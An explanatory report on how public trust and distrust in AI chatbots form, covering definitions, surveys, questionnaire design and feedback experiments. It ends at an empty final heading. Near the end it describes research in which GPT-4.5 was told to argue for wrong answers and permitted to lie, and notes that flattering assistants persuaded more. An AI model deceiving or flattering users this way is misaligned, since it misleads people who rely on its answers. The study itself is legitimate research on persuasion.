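# User distrust as evidence of AI harm, and how public trust in AI tools forms

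## What trust, distrust and harm mean for an AI system

Trust in an AI system is the attitude of counting on it to do what one expects, without checking each time. Psychologists studied trust in automatic machinery years before chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, became widely used. Philosophers still argue about whether the word "trust" applies to machines at all. The subject matters in practice because many people use chatbots and say they distrust them.

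A retired teacher might use a chatbot for a year to draft letters, convert recipes and, once, explain a tax form. Even if it has never failed her as far as she knows, she might still tell a pollster that she doesn't trust it.

Her answer raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Is her distrust evidence that the chatbot does harm? Is it a harm in itself, as a life of worry and suspicion might be? Or does it cause harm, for instance by leading her to ignore a correct warning about two medicines that should not be taken together? A cough can likewise be a sign of infection, unpleasant to have, and a way of spreading the illness. A doctor who knows how unpleasant a cough is still has to find out what caused it. In the same way, the teacher's distrust could lead her to ignore a useful warning without being evidence of anything about the chatbot.

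### The basic terms

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common definition of trust in the field, which Lee and See wrote for automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. The teacher would trust her chatbot in this sense if she sent the letters it wrote without reading them.

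Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a system says, whatever one thinks of it. The teacher relies on the chatbot every time she cooks from a converted recipe, and she can do so daily while distrusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on how people use AI advice, points out that someone may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. Trust and reliance can also differ when nobody is forced to use the system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements to about the same extent after advice from either.

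A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. A chatbot that gets nearly every recipe right is trustworthy for recipes even if nobody believes it is. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. If the chatbot is good with thank-you notes but poor with drug doses, a user with calibrated trust lets it write the note and looks up the dose herself.

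Overreliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, for example if the doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis because a machine produced it. Researchers have studied underreliance less, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can do as much damage.

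Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the chatbot gives the teacher a wrong deadline for her tax form and she pays a late fee. The chatbot has harmed her if she would otherwise have read the right date on the form, but not if she would have missed the deadline anyway. A wrong answer that nobody acts on also does no harm.

An untrustworthy system does not necessarily cause harm, and a trustworthy one still can. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates people's risk of future illness, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Even if independent agencies have certified the program, a customer who pays more because of it has a reason to distrust it. Anyone who infers harm from distrust therefore makes two inferences, first from the user's attitude to the system's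 quality, and then from that quality to the system's effects on people.

A generic user is a member of the public about whose experience with the system we know nothing more. The teacher is not quite a generic user, because we know she spent a year using the system for letters and recipes. She would be one if the only record we had were her "no" in the pollster's file.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whether a user's trust is a mistake depends on the system as well as on the user.

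| | The user trusts the system | The user does not trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is reliable at the task** | No mistake: she cooks from a correct conversion. | Mistake: she discards a correct conversion and guesses. |
| **The system is unreliable at the task** | Mistake: she pays her tax on a date the chatbot made up. | No mistake: she checks the date on the form and pays on time. |

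A campaign that aimed only to raise trust would move people out of the top right cell, but also into the bottom left one. That is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts reliance as appropriate only when a person uses good advice and refuses bad advice.

The table sorts systems by their general reliability, while overreliance and underreliance concern single answers. Calibrated trust can therefore reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. A chatbot that is right nineteen times out of twenty on a task deserves a good deal of trust on that task, and a user who gives it that trust will probably act on the wrong answer too.

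*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave correct advice on 75% of trials. Out of every 1,000 trials, participants rejected the advice on 208 of the 750 where it was right and followed it on 153 of the 250 where it was wrong. Wrongful rejections were more numerous because there was more good advice to reject, but participants were more likely to misjudge bad advice, accepting about 61% of it while rejecting only 28% of the good.

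About two thirds of the 305 rejections were errors. Accepting every answer would have been the right call on 750 trials, whereas participants using their own judgement were right on 639. When a system is mostly right, a user's refusal to follow it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong. These figures also measure behaviour, so some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with distrust.

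The experimenters also varied the interface. In one condition, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice. Participants in the second condition were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when they should.

### Why distrust is more than low trust

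The right-hand column of the table groups together people who differ a good deal. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may lack trust in it only because they have no opinion of it. Distrust, by contrast, is an expectation that the system will fail or work against one's interests. Paaßen and colleagues trace this idea to the organisational psychologist Lewicki, who wrote of "confident negative expectations". People can also decline to use something without distrusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a person who does not ask a colleague for help because the colleague is very busy.

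Scharowski and colleagues tested whether people's answers reflect a distinction between trust and distrust. They had 1,485 Americans each watch two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, where the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian or the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. After each video, the viewers filled in a standard questionnaire with seven statements expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Two underlying scores accounted for the twelve answers better than one did, which suggests that distrust is not simply the opposite of trust. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but short of the −1 expected of exact opposites. Pleasant feelings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

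That is decent but not conclusive evidence. The two-score model still missed one of the thresholds the researchers used for good fit. All five distrust statements are also worded negatively, and people answer negative statements somewhat differently whatever the topic, so some of the separation may come from the wording.

Psychologists who treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions hold that a person can have both toward the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes it as fairly uncontroversial that nobody can trust and distrust someone about the same matter at once. Most of this conflict disappears once one specifies what the trust is for. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) treated trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with some particular thing. Parents who trust a babysitter with their child have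 not trusted her to repaint the nursery purple. Everett and colleagues similarly argue that the question of whether people trust AI should be "Trust which AI to do what?"

The teacher can trust her chatbot with letters but distrust it on medicines, and she may be right to do both. Paaßen and colleagues consider this mix appropriate for a user who understands a system's limits, and include it in what they call healthy distrust.

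Even on a single task, a person may trust an AI system in some respects and not in others. Psychologists commonly divide trust into judgements of whether the other party is competent (ability), principled (integrity) and on one's side (benevolence). *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the three separately in 270 Reddit users who saw an AI assistant beside a post. After allowing for how intelligent the assistant seemed, the study found that users who saw it as more like a person also thought it better disposed towards them, but did not reliably think it more able or more principled. Someone who tells a pollster that they don't trust AI could have a low opinion of it on any of these three points.

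### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Some philosophers would say that the pollster's question makes no sense. Their argument starts from Baier's view that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine rather than his good will. Baier also described customers who keep buying food at a shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves. Their trust is gone, but they still rely on the security guards and the owner's wish for profit.

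The sceptics about trust in AI conclude from this that trust exposes a person to betrayal, that only a being with motives or commitments can betray, and that a chatbot has neither. In their view, people can rely on a chatbot as they rely on a chair, but it is a category mistake to speak of trusting it.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that most readers have overstated Baier's claim. She wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Being let down is milder than betrayal, and a user whose chatbot invents a source may well say they felt let down. But Baier tied being let down, like betrayal, to good will, so this supports the case for trust in machines less than it might seem to.

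Another reply to the sceptics is based on how people behave rather than on the concept of trust. Everett and colleagues argue that even if the sceptics are right about machines, people may still treat AI systems as social agents. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which developed a questionnaire for such trust, found no clear statistical boundary between how people trust each other and how they trust AI. However, Mao and colleagues mention a recent replication with familiar desktop computers, which gave narrower support than earlier work for the idea that people apply social rules to machines. A sceptic can also accept all these findings, because people can be mistaken in treating a thing as a social agent.

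*Caveat Usor* takes a middle position that seems the most useful for thinking about harm. It treats trust as a cluster of attitudes. Some require a trustee with feelings and motives, but one is just to stop questioning whether a thing is doing its job. A person can take that attitude to a bathroom scale or a chatbot, and should be ready to drop it at signs of malfunction. This kind of attitude is enough for the case of the teacher's tax deadline, because if she doesn't check a wrong date, she pays the same late fee whether or not a philosopher would call her attitude trust.

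### The assistant and its developer

Under the sceptics' argument, the company that made the chatbot could still betray its users, because companies consist of people, who have motives and make promises. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. It also separates two things a user may expect of either: competence, meaning the ability to do the job, and alignment, meaning that it serves the user's values and interests.

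Their example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her. The assistant has not malfunctioned, and the flights may be good. She has misjudged the developer's interests, and she could use the assistant for years without finding out.

People seem to respond to who provides an AI system. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university that offers its own chatbot, adapted from a commercial service mainly in the parts users see, such as the logo and colours. The 116 respondents who used both reported more trust in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT, and said they noticed fewer made-up answers from it. The survey can't isolate the effect of branding, because the university's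 chatbot also kept users' chats out of model training, which is a sound reason to prefer it.

All this makes the teacher's answer less puzzling. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) sorted 197,618 Reddit posts about generative AI by attitude and the reason for it. Personal experience was the most frequent reason for trust or distrust, but the categories also included news reports, friends' experiences, and views of the companies responsible. If the teacher's "no" is about the company, perhaps because she suspects it of selling what she types, a year of good letters and recipes gives her little reason to change her answer. She could distrust the company and still think the chatbot is very good at recipes.

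## What surveys of public trust measure and find

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. The share who use chatbots had risen to 49%, from 33% in August 2024, but confidence in companies and government had not improved. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" stayed at 59%, and the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

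The rise in use is probably real, although Pew changed the opening of its question from "Have you ever used" in 2024 to "Do you ever use" in 2026. Someone who had tried a chatbot once and given up would have said yes to the first version but would probably say no to the second, so the new wording should, if anything, have made use look lower.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's research notes, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). In the six countries with figures for earlier years, weekly use of tools such as ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and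 news report 2025*, 2025). It reached 51% in 2026, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary by one of the new report's authors. Attitudes to AI in journalism hardly changed over those two years. Only 12% of respondents are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 67% for news made by people.

Both samples have weaknesses, so the changes these surveys show over time are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Pew reports a response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage, and weights the answers to match the population. YouGov's respondents are volunteers who took part online, and are probably more at ease with chatbots than the average person. This may partly explain why the Reuters Institute's survey found weekly use of 49% in the United States, when only about 34% of Pew's respondents, six months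 earlier, used a chatbot several times a week or more.

### Trust in the answers

These flat and falling figures measure trust in companies, regulators and newsrooms. Trust in AI answers is much higher, at least among people who ask for them. Simon reports that across the nine countries, 75% of people who had asked an AI factual questions believed its answers, as did 76% of those who had asked for advice. Only small minorities expressed distrust. Rising use of chatbots alongside low confidence in the institutions around them therefore does not mean that most users disbelieve what they read.

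Trust is lower in polls of the whole population, partly because they include so many non-users. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. These percentages imply that only about one respondent in nine was a user (0.11 × 44 + 0.89 × 17 ≈ 20), so the overall figure mostly reflects the opinions of non-users.

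Even if users trust chatbots more than non-users do, a survey taken at one moment can't show whether using a chatbot caused that trust. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, and someone who tried one, got a bad answer and gave up now counts as a non-user.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain low trust either. The Reuters Institute's nine-country survey included a test of knowledge about AI, drawn from 52 true-or-false statements. According to fg-zettelkasten, among people equally aware of AI, those who scored higher used and trusted it slightly less because they knew more about its limitations.

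The two Reuters Institute surveys also give quite different figures for users. In one, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots. In the other, 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted what they got. The surveys covered different countries, which may explain some of the gap. Respondents in the first survey may also have been judging chatbot news in general, much of which they had never seen, while those in the second were judging answers they had asked for and perhaps checked.

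### How one person can use a chatbot and distrust it

Population totals alone can't show how many chatbot users distrust AI. If 49% of Americans use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in AI companies, at least 8% of adults must be in both groups (49 + 59 − 100), or about one user in six. Similarly, 71% expect AI to make personal information less secure, so at least 20% of adults must both expect this and use chatbots, or about two users in five. The real overlaps are probably well above these minimums.

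People who do both may simply find chatbots convenient. In Simon's survey, 64% said they use AI because it gives faster and easier answers, and only 21% because it gives more reliable information than other sources. The second figure is compatible with three quarters of those who ask factual questions trusting the answers, since a person can believe that a chatbot and an encyclopedia are equally accurate and pick the chatbot because it is quicker.

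The stakes also matter. The retired teacher who distrusts her chatbot can still let it draft a thank-you note, since she will read the note before sending it and can fix a clumsy sentence in a minute. On more serious matters, she can use the chatbot without trusting it if she checks every answer. The Digital News Report chapter has some evidence on how often people check. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn more about its source. These answers are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible.

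Other people have little choice about using AI. In the nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week, many of them presumably while looking for ordinary web pages. Some of the 38% of employed Americans who use chatbots at work may have employers who expect it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, and that their worries about privacy and trust do not appear to stop them.

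People can use chatbots without trusting them, and can avoid them for reasons other than distrust. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users why they avoid chatbots, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, making it the most common. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next.

### What the distrust is about

The surveys cover at least six different objects of trust or worry, and the results vary a good deal between them.

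| What the question is about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one's own factual questions | 75% of those who ask AI such questions trust the answers | Simon |
| News from chatbots in general | 20% trust it | Reuters Institute |
| Whether US companies develop and use AI responsibly | 59% of Americans have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Whether the US government can regulate AI effectively | 67% of Americans have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
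| The security of personal information | 71% of Americans expect AI to make it worse | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AI's effect on society over the next 20 years | 40% of Americans expect a negative effect, 16% a positive one | Gottfried and colleagues |

Only the first two rows are about what chatbots produce, and they measure belief in the answers, not their accuracy. A person could give the most negative reply in each of the other four rows and still think that chatbots nearly always get their facts right.

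Job loss is another common worry. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality. People can fear job loss without thinking that a chatbot's answers are wrong. If anything, the fear makes more sense if the answers are good, because an employer is unlikely to replace a bookkeeper with a program that makes arithmetic errors.

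Many people view chatbots' effects on themselves differently from AI's effects on society. In the American survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults, yet 48% of them expect it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

Politics can also change survey answers when the chatbots have not changed. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. During that period, Republican Donald Trump replaced Democrat Joe Biden as president. The most likely explanation is that many respondents were judging the government. The figure for companies held steady at 59% overall, but a similar split developed. The parties hardly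 differed in 2024, but by 2026 the figure was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

Distrust can be even narrower, directed at the people behind AI. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is a poll question about the people who run the major AI companies. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), the public trusts AI's makers even less than it trusts AI. The headline "Public distrusts AI" would mislead readers about either result.

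### Differences between countries

Gallup's survey of 37 countries, published five days after Pew's survey, found that optimism about AI outweighs concern. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports this result. Pew's headline finding was that more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. The two findings are compatible, since someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel hopeful about it overall, perhaps because of what it could do for medicine.

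Gallup also found that trust in AI and use of it vary widely between countries, and that people in Western countries report high levels of worry. This is only a rough guide to how rich and poor countries differ, since some rich countries, such as Japan, are not Western. The Digital News Report chapter suggests a similar pattern, with growth in the use of chatbots for news coming largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. People also tended to use chatbots more for news in places where trust in them for news was higher, and this link was considerably stronger than the equivalent one for social media.

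This pattern could have several causes. The Reuters Institute points out that people in the fast-growing markets already get more of their news through online platforms, so a chatbot is a smaller change for them. People with few other good sources of advice may also rate a chatbot more favorably than people with a family doctor do. Differences in answer quality probably explain less, since people in many of these countries use the same few chatbots, although chatbots work better in some languages than in others.

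### How researchers build and test a trust questionnaire

Such comparisons assume that people who give the same answer mean the same thing by it. Psychologists try to make this more likely by asking respondents to rate a series of statements instead of answering a single question. They then test whether the ratings fit together as the theory predicts.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* follows the usual steps for developing a questionnaire. The researchers drew on earlier theories of trust and on interviews, then surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States. They used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the same groups fitted the answers of another 1,426 people. The second sample helps rule out patterns that appeared in the first by chance. Four groups held up, covering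 emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, belief in its good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk.

Research on trust in AI most often uses the twelve-statement questionnaire from the previous section, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People who agreed with its seven trust statements tended strongly to disagree with its five distrust statements, so the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many later studies therefore reversed the five distrust ratings and averaged all twelve ratings into a single trust score.

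This can hide large differences between people. Suppose that respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Someone with no opinion chooses 4 throughout and gets an average of 4.0. Someone with strong mixed feelings chooses 6 throughout, agreeing both that the system is dependable and that she is suspicious of it. Her five distrust ratings become 2s when reversed, so her average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12, or about 4.3. The single score makes the two look nearly identical. With separate scores, the first person has 4 for trust and 4 for distrust, and the second has 6 for each. (A researcher would also want to check that the second person had read the statements.)

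*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a review of studies that measure user trust, criticises the single score for this reason. It cites Spain and colleagues, who tested the questionnaire in 2008 and found that trust and distrust were separate but related factors in people's attitudes to automation. An early test with AI suggested the same, but it was a weak test of the distrust statements because its participants saw only a system that worked well and had little reason to agree with them.

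The 2025 validation study by Scharowski and colleagues avoided this problem because its participants saw an AI fail as well as succeed. It found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust, so either score accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.70 squared is 0.49). A study that reports only a combined score will often rank people in roughly the right order, but it discards the variation that the two scores don't share. Some of that variation is random error, and some is probably real information about who is suspicious and who is merely unimpressed.

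Editing a well-tested questionnaire can make it less valid. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the original wording, for example from "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". The name used for a technology affects how people rate it, so the edited version needs to be tested again, but researchers rarely do this. Translation can also change what a questionnaire measures, so before comparing scores from China and the United States, researchers need evidence that the statements measure the same thing in both countries.

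### What a single question leaves out

If a poll's only question is "Do you trust AI?" and each respondent answers it once, nobody can test whether her answer is consistent with her answers to related questions or whether she would have answered differently on another day.

The word "AI" is a problem in trust surveys because two people who both say they don't trust AI might be thinking of different things, such as a homework chatbot and a science fiction robot. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which type of AI first comes to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos.

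The people who answer "no" also include both those who expect AI to fail them and those who have no particular view. The second group may be large, since Simon found that many people have no clear or strong opinion on whether AI output is trustworthy. The answer doesn't show whether the person has ever used a chatbot, which tasks she has in mind, or whether her complaint is about accuracy, privacy or the company. A longer questionnaire would measure her opinion of AI better, but it still couldn't measure whether AI deserves that opinion.

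Single questions are still useful because they are cheap to ask, and a pollster who repeats one in the same words every year can detect a change in mood, as Pew did with confidence in government regulation. But to learn what a change means, the pollster has to ask more specific questions. The teacher's "no" would be far more informative if the pollster had also asked her what she last used a chatbot for, whether she believed the answer, and whether she checked it.

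## How users learn from an assistant's record of right and wrong answers

The retired teacher has used her chatbot for letters and recipes for a year. How well she can judge it depends on how often she found out whether its answers were right. People learn how far to trust an adviser by repeatedly taking advice, seeing how it turned out, and adjusting their trust before they ask again. The second step, finding out soon after taking advice whether it was correct, is called ground-truth feedback.

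### How far trust should move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's beliefs about an AI with those of an ideal learner. Suppose a user expects a share *p* of the AI's answers to be right, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen *S* answers. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, she should expect the AI to be right this often:

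(*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

If the teacher starts out expecting 80% of the assistant's answers to be right, and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers, four wrong answers should lower it to 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. Four right answers should raise it only to 12 ÷ 14, or 86%. If her starting estimate was a hunch with the weight of two answers, the four wrong ones should lower it to 27%.

In the study, 240 Americans did three tasks with an AI's help: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI gave scripted answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each of the ten rounds in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required.

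*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that this average combines two different responses. About 67% of the time, participants gave exactly the same estimate after feedback as before it. When they did change it, they moved about as far as the formula required. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, since people round their answers and may not bother to move a slider for a small change. But participants who kept the same estimate throughout each task hadn't simply been right from the start. They finished about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

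Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on another. With real chatbots, some carry-over is sensible, because a better model is often better at many things. But a year of good recipes could also raise the teacher's trust in the chatbot's answers about medicines, even though she has no record of how accurate those answers are.

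People also react to errors when money is at stake, but only a little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten diagrams drawn by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents, so bids fell by only about 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so a low bid could also reflect doubts about their own skill.

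The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance.

With practice, people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, as well as how often it is right overall. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI that overstated or understated its confidence. They even learned to cope with one that was less accurate when it was more confident.

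### Where the loop breaks

Participants in the grammar and travel experiment saw the correct answer immediately after every round. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is unusual outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to spot a mistake. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Other results are ambiguous, since an employer can reject an application for many reasons besides the cover letter. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

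The teacher's tasks differ in how soon and how clearly she can tell that the chatbot made a mistake. If a cake fails, she has reason to suspect the recipe conversion that same afternoon, though a hot oven could also be the cause. If the chatbot gives her the wrong tax deadline, the late-fee letter may arrive months later, and by then she may blame her own memory.

Users can get feedback on an assistant's accuracy by checking its answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One of the selective checkers looked things up only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. This habit is efficient, but it makes the chatbot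 seem more accurate than it is, because the user doesn't check plausible errors and so never counts them against it.

The same survey asked about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a chatbot. About two thirds of users had noticed one, and 14% couldn't tell whether they had. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Someone who expected errors from the start has little to revise, so unchanged trust isn't always a failure to learn. The losses are also hard to interpret, because some participants seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination.

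Even a user who checks every answer has trouble estimating a low error rate. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who checks 20 answers has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%. If she finds no mistakes in 20 answers, she can be fairly sure the chatbot is wrong less than a fifth of the time, but she can't tell whether it is wrong once in 20 answers or once in 100. That difference could matter a great deal if she is asking about drug doses.

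### Four experiments with reliable and unreliable advisers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to find out how much the missing feedback matters. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing any data.

Each participant first answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. One was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). Every question had two possible answers, and participants answered about half the questions correctly. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

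In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four, so participants could not judge its accuracy from agreement alone. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

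The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The table gives the share of participants who took the adviser's side in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Significant difference? |
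|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | Only between always right and always wrong |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | No |
| 3 (conversations) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | Yes |
| 3 (conversations) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% | No |
| 4 (AI adviser) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | Yes |
| 4 (human adviser) | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested | No |

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, and their trust followed the adviser's record to some extent. Yet 61% still sided with an assistant they had just seen get four questions wrong in a row. Guesswork explains part of this, because the fifth question was one each participant had felt very unsure about. But the 61% was significantly higher than the roughly 40% the researchers estimated would have switched by chance.

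Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but without feedback. There was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an assistant that had been wrong four times and one that had been right four times.

Comparing these two experiments is risky because they took place at different times, perhaps with different kinds of students. In Experiment 3, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth question the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and having the assistant always argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students and the one with a record of errors persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The difference without feedback was not statistically significant,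 so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser.

The 67% of students who gave up a correct answer because they trusted the assistant deserve as much attention as the 48%. They had good reason to trust it, because it had been right four times out of four, and they could not have predicted its first lie from feedback on those four answers.

Instead of having a conversation, some students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without arguing for it. These hints persuaded fewer people than the conversations did, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the reliable source and 6% followed the unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may therefore learn about a chatbot by noting how often it is right, without forming anything like a relationship with it. Conversation does seem to make an assistant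 more persuasive, and Jones and colleagues found that assistants that flattered the participant early on tended to persuade more.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

Students without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the correct answer and 48% of the time if it was not. But students who had resisted the assistant's false claims were no harder to persuade in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

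This kind of resistance also depends on already having a firm opinion. Across conversations in which the assistant's record gave no hint about whether its current claim was true, participants who were 50% confident in their original answer found true and false claims almost equally persuasive. Among those who were 90% confident, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Someone who asks a chatbot because she has no idea of the answer gets little of this protection. Confidence was also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

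People's statements about the assistant also differed from their behavior. In Experiment 1, participants who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed it.

Without feedback, participants' ratings were only loosely related to the assistant's quality. In Experiment 2, participants correctly said that the always-right assistant had made fewer false statements than the others. But they gave the half-right and always-wrong assistants the same average score of 4.0 out of 7, although the always-wrong assistant had been wrong twice as often. Their opinions were weakly related to the assistant's accuracy, but the researchers detected no relationship between its accuracy and participants' choices in the fifth conversation.

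### Trust that starts high

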